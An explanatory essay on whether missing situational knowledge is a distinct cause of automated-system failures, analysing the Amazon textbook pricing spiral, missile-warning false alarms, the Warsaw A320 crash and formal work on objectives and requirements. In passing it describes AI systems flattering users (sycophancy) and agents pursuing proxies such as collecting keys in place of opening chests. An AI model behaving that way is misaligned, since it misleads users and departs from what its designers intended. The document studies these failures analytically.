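# Is context ignorance a distinct cause of failure in automated systems?

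## The four explanations and a first example

Context ignorance occurs when an automated system acts without a fact about its situation that would have changed the right action. It matters most in systems that have wide powers but little information about the world. A program may trade shares, rank patients or stop a family's benefit payments while storing only a few numbers about the market, the patients or the family. When such a program does harm, there are three other possible explanations: its makers gave it the wrong goal, its code has a bug, or someone manipulated it. Researchers disagree about whether a missing fact is a separate cause or just another way of describing one of these three, and the answer affects what people fix afterwards.

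### A textbook for $23.7 million

In April 2011 a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print 1992 textbook by Peter Lawrence. Fifteen used copies were on sale from $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen (2011) described what he saw when he kept returning to the page in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*.

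Two sellers, with the account names profnath and bordeebook, were using software to set their prices. Once a day profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later bordeebook's program set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. If *b* is bordeebook's price before a round, its price after the round is

1.270589 × 0.9983 × *b* ≈ 1.2684 × *b*

Each round therefore raised the prices by almost 27 per cent, and they doubled about every three days. On the day of the failed purchase, bordeebook's price was about $2.2 million. Ten rounds would multiply that by 1.2684 to the tenth power, or about 10.8, giving $23.7 million. This fits the dates in January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), which, quoting CNN, reports that Eisen watched the prices from 8 to 18 April. He saw the price peak on 18 April at $23,698,655.93.

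The two rules had no stable price. When the product of the two multipliers is above 1, prices rise without limit, and when it is below 1, they fall towards zero. Given profnath's multiplier, any markup by bordeebook of more than about 0.17 per cent would make prices climb. The climb may have gone on for some time before anyone noticed, since prices starting at $135 take about 51 daily rounds, or seven weeks, to reach the peak.

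On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23. Bordeebook's soon dropped to $134.97, again 1.27059 times as much, so its pricing rule was still running. UPI (2011) reported Eisen's guess that an Amazon worker had noticed the prices and corrected them by hand. A week later the newsletter AskWoody found only one new copy on the site, listed by bordeebook at $976.98. It is unclear what bordeebook's program was basing its price on by then, but the correction had evidently changed the price without fixing the cause.

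The harm was slight. A laboratory went without a new copy, and two sellers probably lost a sale. The case is useful because the rules are simple enough to write down in full and each of the four explanations has some merit.

### Trying the explanations on the pricing programs

| Cause | Meaning | What someone who accepts it will change |
|---|---|---|
| Objective misspecification | The system's goal, target or score differs from what its makers or the public wanted | The goal |
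| Software defect | The program does not do what its specification says (a bug) | The code |
| Adversarial exploitation | Someone deliberately produces inputs or conditions that make the system act to its owner's or others' harm | The attacker's access or incentives |
| Context ignorance | The system lacks a fact about its situation that would have changed the right action, and acts anyway | The information that reaches the system, or its freedom to act without it |

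A specification is a statement of what a program must do with its inputs. Checking that a program meets its specification is different from checking that the specification serves its purpose, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) treats the two as separate areas of research. The pricing programs appear to pass the first check. Eisen inferred their rules from the prices, not the code, but the ratios held to several digits for more than a week, which makes a bug unlikely. He complained that the programs had no "sanity check" on their results, but that omission is a defect only if the specification required one, and nothing suggests that it did.

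Nobody attacked either seller, but somebody could have. Once Eisen and his colleagues could predict the next price to five significant digits, they started thinking about ways to exploit it.

The case for a wrong objective is better. Each rule served a sensible aim. The seller profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else. Eisen's preferred explanation for bordeebook is that it had no copy, relied on its better customer ratings to attract buyers, and needed a margin to cover the cost of buying the book elsewhere if an order came in. Such rules were ordinary. *Robo-pricing gone wrong* (Hern, 2012) quotes a Financial Times report that sellers could use third-party software to stay, for example, $1 below their rivals. But a rival's price is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what matters, which here is the price a buyer will pay. A proxy can diverge from its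 target. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives the example of an agent that learned to open chests with keys and, in the process, acquired the goal of collecting keys. Where keys were plentiful, it gathered them and ignored the chests. In April 2011 the rival's price was more than 100,000 times the value of the book.

Context ignorance also fits this case. Neither program represented the fact that the other seller's price was a response to its own, or the fact that no textbook sells for millions. Evidence for the second fact was on the same web page, where used copies started at $35.54. Each program had a narrow world model, meaning that it represented the world through a small set of variables and assumptions. That set may have contained only the rival's current price.

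For systems that learn, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, give an exact condition for a world model that is too narrow. Let *Q*(·|*a*) be the true probabilities of the consequences of an action *a*, and let *Q*θ(·|*a*) be the probabilities under a model θ that the system is able to represent. The system's models are misspecified if, for some action,

min over θ of D_KL( *Q*(·|*a*) ‖ *Q*θ(·|*a*) ) > 0

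where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly one set of probabilities stands in for another. In words, even the best model available to the system is wrong about what that action does, and more data will not help. The pricing programs did not learn, but they were in a similar position. A program that can only treat the rival's price as given will never discover that it is pushing that price up itself.

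The programs also had more action authority than their world models could support. Action authority is what a system may do without a person's approval, and both programs could publish any price. Requiring a person to confirm prices above $1,000 would have stopped the spiral. This rule would have limited the damage without fixing the goal, the code or the programs' information, so its success would not show what caused the spiral.

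People who classify such incidents professionally do not necessarily use these four categories. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 528*, an automatic classifier filed the case under "lack of capability or robustness". The entry names Amazon as the system's developer and deployer, although by Eisen's account the rules belonged to the two sellers.

### The repair test

One way to choose between the explanations is the repair test, which identifies the single change that would have prevented the harm if everything else had stayed the same: a different objective, corrected code, added information, or no attacker.

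Two of these changes would do nothing for the pricing programs, because there was no attacker to remove and the code already followed its rules. The other two, supplying the missing information and correcting the objective, are harder to separate. Suppose someone had given profnath's program the fact that a new copy of this book is worth roughly $100. With its rule unchanged, the program would still have multiplied bordeebook's price by 0.9983, because the rule doesn't use that fact. If the ratio was the program's objective, then the added information doesn't fix the failure and the objective is to blame. But it is odd to call the ratio profnath's objective, since the seller presumably wanted to sell a book at a good price and chose the ratio as a means to that end. If the program had pursued the seller's actual aim, the fact would have been enough to prevent the failure.

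So the verdict depends on whether the multiplier counts as the goal or the method. A price ceiling is similarly hard to classify. One line of code that refused any price above $500 would have ended the spiral, and an engineer could fairly describe that line as a fact about books, a correction to the goal, or a clause missing from the specification. It seems more natural to call the multiplier a method, which favours context ignorance, but this relies on a guess about what the two booksellers wanted. Formal versions of the test avoid the guess by fixing the objective in advance.

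### Who lacked the fact

In every case of context ignorance the system lacks the fact. It makes a large difference who else had it.

Sometimes the designers also lacked knowledge of the context. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, describe how a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor. The problem was discovered only after the product had reached Asia. Its designers had apparently not considered that a customer might be lying on the floor.

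In other cases, people in the organisation know a fact that the system lacks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, points out that medical staff often pass on key information by word of mouth. An AI system that reads only the digital records may make a poor decision about a patient whose situation the ward staff understand.

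Other facts concern one moment in one place, so the designers could not have supplied them. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that tells a normally funny joke about death to a user who is at a funeral and has not mentioned it. The system is ignorant here, but it would be harsh to call its designers ignorant, since they may know that people attend funerals.

The pricing programs lacked two facts. The sellers knew the first, a plausible price, since any bookseller knows that a developmental biology textbook does not cost $2 million, but they had not given it to their software. Probably nobody involved knew the second, that the two programs were linked. Prevention depends on who has the missing fact. If the organisation already has it, someone has to make it available to the system. If the designers lack it, they need trials in the places where people will use the product. If nobody can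 supply it in advance, the remaining options are to let the system request it when needed or to narrow what the system may do alone.

### Why the diagnosis matters

A wrong diagnosis can make things worse. Self-driving cars in Boston, instructed not to run into obstacles, stopped for seagulls that stood in the road and would not move. According to Saisubramanian and colleagues, the objective was sound, but the cars lacked the information that they could edge forward to startle the birds and then drive on. Engineers solved the problem by adding it. If they had blamed the objective and weakened the rule about obstacles, they would have ended the delay but made the cars dangerous.

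The diagnosis also determines where research effort goes. Shah and colleagues sort harms by the remedies they need. They call it misalignment when an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. They use "knowingly" broadly, to include cases where anything in the system or its training would predict the harm. They call it a mistake when the system did not know, as when an AI agent overloads a power line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. For misalignment they propose better oversight during training, and monitoring and access controls afterwards. For mistakes they suggest more capable systems, keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, "shields" that check each action before it takes effect, and deployment in stages. They then set mistakes aside, arguing that ordinary safety engineering makes severe harm from them much less likely. If many apparent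 cases of misalignment are really cases of missing information, or the reverse, research effort is wrongly divided between the two.

### Three positions

Some researchers treat context ignorance, under various names, as a separate cause. Saisubramanian and colleagues argue that a system can cause harm just because its model is incomplete, even when its objective matches what users want. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a class of accidents in which the formal objective is correct and the system would behave well with perfect beliefs, but its training data are too poor or its model too limited.

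Others hold that context ignorance reduces to one of the remaining causes, and the same paper offers them some support. Amodei and colleagues discuss a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the way. They class this as a wrong objective, because a goal that leaves out the vase implicitly expresses indifference to it. On this view, an apparent gap in the system's knowledge is often a gap in its goal. This explanation is persuasive for the vase, since a robot with perfect knowledge of the vase would still knock it over. It is less persuasive for the seagulls, where knowledge alone was enough.

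Xu and colleagues argue for a reduction in the opposite direction. They trace sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, to a system that cannot distinguish approval from accuracy. Its flattering answers produce feedback that confirms its flawed picture of the world, so the behaviour can persist even when the designers adjust the rewards. They tested their predictions on six families of language models and concluded that safety depends more on the system's built-in beliefs than on the size of its rewards. If they are right, some of what people call misalignment is ignorance. The two reductions cannot both identify the more basic cause, and since each looks plausible on its own examples, there is some reason to suspect that neither holds everywhere.

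A third position is that the search for a single cause is a mistake. Shah and colleagues warn that their own groups overlap and leave things out. In the *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Singapore AISI, 2026, digital edition), Bengio and colleagues attribute most safety failures to poor risk management as well as to the system's design. The price of *The Making of a Fly* gives this position some support, because it took two multipliers, no upper limit and several weeks of inattention to reach $23.7 million. Still, a sensible ceiling in either program would have prevented this, and people who have to fix a system need to know which changes would work.

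## Missing knowledge and software defects

The booksellers' programs apparently did what their specifications required, so the missing price ceiling was not a defect in the strict sense. But the specifications themselves may have been defective. If so, context ignorance is one kind of software defect and doesn't need its own name.

### What a specification takes for granted

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson (1997), in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*, separated three kinds of statement that engineers tend to run together. A requirement, R, describes what people want to be true in the world once the system is running. A specification, S, describes what the machine must do, and it mentions only things that the machine can sense or control. Domain assumptions, W, describe how the surrounding world behaves whatever the machine does. The three should fit together like this:

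W ∧ S ⇒ R

In words, if the world fits the description in W and the machine behaves as specified in S, people get what they wanted. Zave has since written that the environment is the only thing that matters for requirements. For example, people want a radar program because they want to know whether missiles are coming.

The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a set of definitions that its students take from the 1997 paper, limits the environment to the part of the real world relevant to the project. Somebody has to decide what is relevant, and they may get it wrong. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a literature survey, finds that checking requirements depends heavily on knowledge of the domain, including its constraints and risks.

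Carl Gunter, Elsa Gunter, Jackson and Zave (2000) extended the model in *A Reference Model for Requirements and Specifications*. They added the program, P, and the machine that runs it, M, which gives engineers two things to show:

M ∧ P ⇒ S

W ∧ S ⇒ R

They also divided the environment into what is visible to the machine and what is hidden from it. Requirements usually concern hidden things, such as whether a missile is in the air, but a specification can mention only visible ones, such as a radar echo. W connects the two. If the connection is wrong, the machine can do everything in S and still not meet R.

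W can be inadequate in two ways. It may contain a false statement, or its statements may all be true but too weak to guarantee R. For example, a radar designer could truthfully write "missiles return echoes", but the design needed "only missiles return echoes".

### A rising moon, a training tape and a faulty chip

On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, signalled that many Soviet missiles were heading for the United States. Its radar was picking up reflections from the risen moon. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) bases its account of the incident on newspaper reports of the time. The officers who conferred about the warning did not believe it, because the station was new, international tension was fairly low and the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York. When the staff worked out what was happening and tried to override the system, they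 failed at first because an iceberg had cut an undersea cable.

In this case, R was that the station should report an attack when, and only when, missiles were coming. S was presumably that it should report one when echoes of a certain kind arrived. Meeting S would satisfy R only if nothing but missiles produced such echoes, and the moon produced them too. On Smith's account, the program did nothing wrong in terms of its designers' picture of the world, which did not include the moon. The officers avoided the mistake by using facts that the machine did not represent, such as Khrushchev's whereabouts.

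The North American air defence command, NORAD, had further false alarms in 1979 and 1980 that look similar from the outside. In one, a faulty chip put random digits into the count of incoming missiles. This is a failure of M, since the machine could not pass on a number correctly, and no fact about the Soviet Union or the sky would have changed that. Strictly, this is a hardware fault, but it belongs with software defects because both make the system do something other than what S requires.

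The other alarm is harder to classify. An operator mistakenly loaded a training tape simulating a full Soviet attack onto a spare computer. When the main computer then ran into trouble, the spare took over automatically, and for some tense moments people mistook the simulation for a real attack. By Smith's description, the computer processed its input properly, but the input described a simulated attack and nothing available to the computer marked it as an exercise. The incident is therefore a case of context ignorance that began with a human slip, although people often list it with the chip incident as a technical malfunction.

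| What fails | Example from missile warning | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| P departs from S | A program adds up the echoes wrongly (invented) | Software defect |
| M breaks down | A chip puts random digits into the missile count | Hardware fault |
| W is false or too weak | The moon returns an echo; a training tape feeds a live system | Context ignorance |
| R is not what people want | The station reports every rocket launch, when officers need to hear only of attacks (invented) | Objective misspecification |

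An enemy who faked echoes would also make W false, so the model alone does not distinguish ignorance from exploitation. It also does not help anyone find a false assumption in advance. *The Engineering Roles of Requirements and Specification* makes the related criticism that the 2000 version does not explain how to use its distinctions to assure that a system is valid.

### What a proof of correctness proves

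Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist then at Xerox, wrote his paper for a symposium on accidental nuclear war. The US Defense Department was spending millions of dollars on program verification, which uses mathematics to prove programs correct. Smith argued that such a proof would not have prevented the Thule alarm.

Smith argued that designers begin with a model of the problem, which has to leave out most of the world to be useful. They write both the specification and the program in terms of that model. A proof of correctness shows that any system obeying the program will satisfy the specification, but whatever the model omits is missing from both the program and the specification. Smith therefore wanted to call the result "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". The machine, however, acts on the world and not on the model, and he thought there was no theory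 of how the model relates to the world.

Simulations have the same weakness, because designers build them from the model. Only use in the real setting tests the model itself, and nobody would want that test for the missile defence system then under discussion, because it would require a real attack. Smith also doubted that more careful designers would solve the problem. He imagined writing a contract for a refrigerator. The contract could specify, for example, a temperature between 3 and 6 degrees and power use of no more than 200 watts, but the buyer also assumes that the refrigerator won't weigh a ton or hurl things out when the door opens. He thought it impossible to list every such assumption.

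Smith mentioned the size of programs as a separate obstacle, since in 1985 researchers could verify only a few hundred lines. Researchers have long since passed that limit, but his main argument never depended on it. The argument does need amending, because engineers who write W down can also prove that W and S together guarantee R, which goes further than comparing a program with its specification. Having to write "nothing but a missile returns such an echo" might even have led an engineer to think of the moon. But such a proof doesn't show that W is true.

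In *Limiting Program Verification* (1996), the computer scientist Peter Ladkin objects that Smith treats every specification as if it described a scale model. Ladkin argues that some descriptions leave things out without distorting anything. For example, "My jacket is red" is true even though it omits the pockets. He also argues that designers must sometimes be able to describe the world directly, because if they had access to it only through models, they could never tell a good model from a bad one. He concludes that some systems can be proved to do what people intend, such as a program that finds the greatest common divisor of small whole numbers.

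This is a good reply to the claim that proof can never cover intentions, but it offers little reassurance about systems that watch for missiles or pay benefits. Ladkin himself puts the warning system among those where nobody can establish exactly whether the machine matches its users' intentions, and he agrees that requirements are the weak point. He also describes a useful technique for hardware failures. Engineers can rewrite a specification as "either the hardware has failed or condition P holds". If they have proved the program correct and P still fails, the hardware has failed, and they should call a hardware engineer rather than the programmers. He knows of no similar technique for requirements. When W is false, finding the fault may take someone from outside engineering, such as an astronomer.

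### Warsaw, 14 September 1993

The crash of Lufthansa flight 2904 is the aircraft accident that engineers most often use to illustrate a false domain assumption. The Airbus A320, with 70 people on board, ran off the end of a wet runway at Warsaw, hit an embankment and caught fire, and one pilot and one passenger died. These details come from the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994).

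An A320 slows down on the runway with wheel brakes, thrust reversers on its engines, and ground spoilers, which are wing panels that destroy lift and so press the aircraft onto the runway. Spoilers and reversers are dangerous in the air, so the aircraft's logic permitted them only when it detected a landing. The spoilers could deploy only if a load of at least 6,300 kilograms compressed the shock absorber on each main landing gear, or if the wheels on both were turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers could deploy only if both shock absorbers were compressed. The pilots could not override either rule.

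The tower had warned of windshear, a sudden change of wind, and had reported a moderate wind from ahead and to the right. The crew added 20 knots to their approach speed, as Lufthansa's manual allowed, and banked to the right against the crosswind. But a weather front was crossing the airport and the wind had swung round. At touchdown the aircraft had a tailwind of about 18 knots, above its limit of 10. The right gear touched 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The left shock absorber took another nine seconds to compress enough to register, and the aircraft covered a further 755 metres in that time. The spoilers and reversers did not start to work until then. The wheel brakes, which depended on the wheels spinning up, took about four seconds more, and the tyres were sliding on a film of water.

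The spoilers and reversers had to be available on the runway and never in the air. The specification turned this requirement into conditions on shock absorbers and wheel speeds, and the equipment followed those conditions. They were adequate only if an aircraft on the runway always compresses both shock absorbers or spins its wheels, which was false for a fast landing on one leg on a wet surface. The logic was also circular. The shock absorbers could not compress because the wings were still carrying so much of the weight, and the spoilers that would have removed this lift could not deploy until the shock absorbers compressed.

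The pilots had committed themselves to stopping and had selected full reverse thrust, so keeping the spoilers shut at that point protected nobody. This holds even if the aircraft had not really landed and so the logic was right. It is unclear how firmly the left wheels were touching.

The commission's figures can be used for a rough repair test. From the moment the left gear registered until the end of the runway, the aircraft slowed from 154 to 72 knots in about 1,257 metres, an average deceleration of 1.95 m/s². Stopping from speed *v* at deceleration *a* takes a distance of *v*²/2*a*. If the aircraft had begun slowing at this rate when it first touched down, at 170 knots, it would have needed about 1,960 metres and stopped some 70 metres before the end of the runway. If it had begun four seconds later, when the pilots selected full reverse, it would have needed about 140 metres more runway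 than it had left. It would still have hit the embankment 90 metres past the end, though much more slowly. Both estimates are probably optimistic, because tyres grip badly while the wings are carrying the weight.

Clive Leyman, an engineer who had worked on the A320's landing gear, complained in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (1996) that discussion of the role of computers in accidents was mostly qualitative, and he used the official report to put numbers on such questions. Ladkin (1996) reports in *The X-31 and A320 Warsaw Crashes* that Leyman concluded the aircraft would probably have left the runway even if its tyres had not slid on the water. The Warsaw commission named the crew's decisions as the cause and said that design features had also affected what the crew could do. Warsaw therefore clearly involved a false domain assumption, but it is less clear that the assumption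 caused the accident, so the usual summary, that the aircraft crashed because a computer prevented braking, is too strong.

The commission recommended that Airbus look into letting pilots operate the spoilers and reversers in an emergency, whatever the logic had detected. It did not ask Airbus to correct any code. The override would have reduced the system's control over the spoilers and reversers without giving it any more information.

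### Leveson's process models

The pilots at Warsaw were also wrong about their situation. The tower's wind data were out of date, and the bounce of the right gear gave the crew the false impression that both legs had touched down. A cockpit display showed the real wind, but the crew did not act on it.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has built a theory of accidents around errors like these. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she treats any person or thing that controls a process, such as a pilot or a program, as a controller. Every controller needs a process model, which represents the current state of the process and how the controller's actions will change it. Feedback keeps the model up to date. Many accidents happen when the model doesn't match the real state and the controller does something that would have been safe if the model had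 been correct. At Warsaw, neither controller had broken down, but the braking logic registered the aircraft as still in flight, while the crew believed it was firmly on the ground with a headwind.

This account fits context ignorance closely and has the merit of treating people and machines alike. But a process model can also be false because of a bug in the code that updates it, a broken chip or a forged signal. The screens at NORAD showed a false count of missiles after the chip failed, just as they had during the training tape. An investigator who finds a mismatch therefore still has to find out why the model was wrong.

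The car industry makes a similar distinction in its safety standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, where electronics or software do not behave as designed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that remain when everything behaves as designed. These hazards come from "functional insufficiencies", which are either gaps in the specification or limits on what the sensors and algorithms can do. For example, an automatic brake might stop a car because the van in front has a life-size picture of a pedestrian on it, even though no part has malfunctioned. Under ISO 21448, the picture is a triggering condition, a circumstance that exposes the insufficiency.

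The two standards call for different work. Engineers guard against malfunctions by duplicating components and adding circuits that detect faults. To address insufficiencies, they search for triggering conditions on test tracks, in simulation and on the road, and restrict where the function may operate. A second identical camera would protect against a broken lens, but it would not help with the pedestrian on the van because it would capture the same image.

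This division is harder to apply to systems that learn from examples. Nobody fully specifies how a trained network should tell a person from a picture of one, so the network has little specification to violate, and most of its mistakes will count as insufficiencies. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which covers AI in road vehicles, nevertheless separates insufficient outputs from development and hardware errors. Systems that learn from data also still need assumptions about the world. In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, Melanie Mitchell argues, in the spirit of Smith's later work, that however much material such systems train on, there is always an "everything else" outside it.

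### Errors in Voyager and Galileo

Single accidents cannot show how often software errors start from missing knowledge, but *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Lutz, 1993) gives figures for two spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. Robyn Lutz, of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, studied errors that testers had found in the spacecraft's software late in development. She classed 87 errors in Voyager and 122 in Galileo as safety-related, meaning that their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. For each error, she asked what was wrong with the program, what human mistake had led to it, and what weakness in the way people worked had made that mistake likely.

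Her answers to the opening question look like a list of ordinary defects. In 52 per cent of the Voyager errors and 47 per cent of the Galileo ones, a function was present but did not meet its requirements. The rest were missing operations (often a check that an input was reasonable), wrong limits or conditions, and faulty connections between components.

Missing knowledge was a common cause of these errors. Errors within functions came mainly from requirements that developers had not recognised or had misunderstood, and nearly half of the safety-related errors of that sort involved a requirement that nobody had identified. Faulty connections came mostly from poor communication between teams, typically software developers and systems engineers. Many developers worked from false assumptions about the hardware and surroundings in which their code would run. Errors that did not affect safety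 more often began later, in the design.

These figures give some support to the view that missing knowledge and software defects are the same problem described at different levels, since one error can be both a defect in the program and a gap in somebody's knowledge. But it was the developers who lacked the knowledge. A programmer who misreads a requirement may write an ordinary bug, and correcting the code fixes it without giving the machine any new fact. The coding errors in Arkansas's program for allocating home care would count as defects for the same reason, whatever the programmers had misunderstood. Lutz's percentages therefore measure how often developers' ignorance leads to errors, which is a broader category than context ignorance in the finished system.

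The study also has a bias in the other direction. All 209 errors were found in testing, so it could not include gaps that the testers shared with the designers. Such gaps do turn up later. *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004) reports that engineers of complicated systems, especially spacecraft, continue to discover requirements after deployment. *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, by the same two researchers, examines how in-flight anomalies on seven spacecraft led engineers to change the requirements for critical software.

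NASA likewise found in 2023 that 40 per cent of the software errors it had reviewed were missing code, in some cases because nobody had anticipated the situation. It recommends testing under abnormal conditions, with real sensors connected, to find the missing logic. Leveson goes further in a column quoted by egdaylight, writing that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements." If so, bugs in the narrow sense are a minor cause of these accidents. But "unsafe requirements" covers false assumptions, incomplete specifications and wrong goals, so her claim does not show how many of the accidents result from missing knowledge.

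### Is a missing requirement a defect?

The case for counting missing knowledge as a software defect is partly a matter of definition. In the discussion Ladkin records, Peter Mellor, an expert on aviation software, argued that a software bug is a design fault located in the software, and that the design is at fault if the system behaves undesirably. He pointed out that Airbus could have changed the braking behaviour at Warsaw by altering the program or by fitting a switch that closed under a lighter load, so it is often pointless to argue about which part had the bug. On this view, the missing moon and the missing price ceiling were both bugs.

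The usual answer is that testing against the specification cannot find a gap in the specification. The program will pass every test that engineers derive from the specification, and a proof that it satisfies the specification will succeed. Ladkin adds that software and hardware can replace each other, as Mellor's own example shows, but neither can replace a specification. He also observes that engineers can in principle prove that a program meets its specification, but have only rules of thumb for judging whether the specification is complete. One such rule is to write the requirements twice in different formal languages and prove the versions equivalent. This exposes many omissions, though presumably not those that both versions share.

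That answer is correct, but it establishes less than people usually claim. It separates errors in specifications from errors in code, but not missing knowledge of the world from other errors in specifications. In an example from Smith's paper, someone specifies a program that takes a number C and returns numbers A and B whose product is C. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14, which satisfies the specification, but the person wanted 2 and 7. They rule out 1, and the next version returns −1 and −14. No test against the specification would have caught either result, yet the person wasn't ignorant of anything about the world and had just forgotten to write down part of what they wanted.

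A system can also lack information without any mistake in its specification. In January 1995 NASA's X-31 research aircraft crashed in California after ice formed in the unheated tubes that supplied air pressures to its flight-control system. One engineer in the discussion called this a bug, and later a design error. But Mary Shafer, a NASA engineer at the centre where the flight took place, explained that the team had deliberately left out the heater and had not modified the control software to cope with ice. According to Ladkin, they had considered the danger and decided not to fly in icing conditions. Their assumption that the aircraft would not meet such conditions was explicit and reasonable, but it did not hold on the day of the crash, and the computer had no means of detecting this.

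What is needed is a test for whether better drafting could have closed the gap, and the distinction between visible and hidden things supplies one. Let *v*(*x*) be everything the machine can sense, now or from its records, in situation *x*, and let *A*(*x*) be the set of actions that would satisfy the requirement there. No specification can be right in both of two situations *x* and *y* if

*v*(*x*) = *v*(*y*) and *A*(*x*) ∩ *A*(*y*) = ∅

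The two situations look identical to the machine but require different actions. S can mention only what is visible to the machine, so it must prescribe the same behaviour in both, and that behaviour will be wrong in one of them.

The objection has merit where this condition does not hold. Anyone with an almanac can predict when and where the moon will rise, so the designers at Thule could have included moonrise in the specification without giving the machine a new sensor. The same is true of a price ceiling on textbooks. It is reasonable to call these omissions defects in the specification, but finding them requires learning more about the moon or the book trade, not rereading the code.

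The Warsaw accident lies somewhere in between. The aircraft's landing gear sensors gave much the same readings for a light touch on a wet runway as for flight. The radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, recorded zero from the first touch onwards, but its readings varied by up to two feet, so it could not have shown reliably that the wheels were down. The pilots' selection of reverse thrust was also evidence that the aircraft had landed, but the logic existed partly to protect the aircraft from pilots who selected it at the wrong moment. A better rule might have combined these signals, but in some landings they would still have left it uncertain whether the aircraft was on the ground.

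The training tape meets the condition because a good simulation of an attack gives the computer the same input as a real attack but requires a different response. No one could have fixed this by describing the desired behaviour more carefully. Either the exercise data had to carry a mark the computer could detect, or someone with other sources of information had to check the warning before anyone acted on it, as the officers did in 1960.

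## Missing knowledge and wrong objectives

Where better drafting cannot help, as with the training tape, many AI researchers would blame the objective, the quantity that a system is built to maximize. On their view, if a system damages something that its objective leaves out, the objective is wrong, however little the system knew. If this view covers every case of missing knowledge, context ignorance is another name for objective misspecification.

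### Harm to what the objective leaves out

The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) argued in *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment for the website Edge, that a system optimising a function of *n* variables, when its objective depends on only *k* of them, will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those other variables, the outcome may be very bad. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

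Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a formal version of this idea. In their model, people value every attribute of the world, but resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. A robot receives an objective that includes only some of these attributes. If its optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible value there. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an included attribute, and get a higher score, so that state could not have been final.

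The paper's example is a service that recommends content. People care about its advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The service has a score for each, and the squares of the four scores can add up to no more than 100. Suppose that no score can fall below zero and that the service starts with 3, 3, 6 and 6, a total of 18. If the objective counts only revenue and engagement, with equal weight, the best result is about 7.1 for each of them and zero for diversity and well-being. The total falls to about 14.1. An objective that counted all four equally would bring each score to 5, for a total of 20.

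Leaving something out is not always so harmful. A second theorem guarantees serious harm only if gains in other attributes cannot make up for an unlimited loss of one attribute, and if the unmentioned attribute can fall far enough.

The model sets no limit on what the robot knows, and the robot causes harm by reaching the state that is best by its own objective. The theorem therefore proves that a wrong objective can cause harm even when the robot is not ignorant of anything. It does not address the claim the reduction needs, which is that ignorance cannot cause harm unless the objective is also wrong.

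Omissions often make an objective wrong, but an objective can also be wrong without leaving anything out. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to agents whose training makes them care about all the attributes that people care about, and gives conditions under which their objectives can still be catastrophic.

Amodei and colleagues, who blamed the objective for the broken vase, say the designer should have formalised something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". But they define a wrong objective as one that leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". This is already a kind of repair test, in which the objective is at fault if the system would still do the damage with perfect knowledge. Harm that perfect knowledge would have prevented falls outside the definition, so anyone who wants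 to reduce all ignorance to bad objectives needs a further argument.

### Treating the stated objective as evidence

To handle incomplete objectives, *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat its stated reward as evidence of what the designer intended, rather than as final. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She never thinks of lava, and her training environments contain none, so a robot that takes her reward literally may later drive through lava.

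The method assumes that designers choose rewards that work well in the environments they have in mind. Let *w*\* be the weights that Alice really places on features such as dirt and grass, and let *w̃* be the weights she wrote down. The probability that she would write *w̃* is

P(*w̃* | *w*\*) ∝ exp( β · E[ *w*\* · φ(ξ) ] )

where φ(ξ) counts the features along a path ξ. The average covers the paths that the robot would take in the training environment if it followed *w̃*, and β expresses how good a designer the method takes Alice to be. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work back from *w̃* to the likely values of *w*\*. Without lava in the training environment, a reward that penalised it heavily would have produced the same behaviour there as one that ignored it, so both remain possible. The robot plans for the worst of the possible rewards and goes round the lava.

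In simulated grids this worked better than following the reward literally. It worked even when the robot had no lava detector and had to rely on raw sensor readings.

The paper seems to support the reduction, since it attributes the lava problem to a misspecified reward. But it also treats the wrong reward as a gap in the robot's knowledge, because the robot doesn't know what Alice wanted. Russell's essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* extends this second idea. By the 1980s, he writes, AI researchers had accepted that machines would be uncertain about the state of the world and the effects of their actions, but most still treated the objective as certain. He proposes machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences and which start without knowing what those preferences are. For such a machine, every wrong objective is a case of missing knowledge about people,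 which reverses the reduction.

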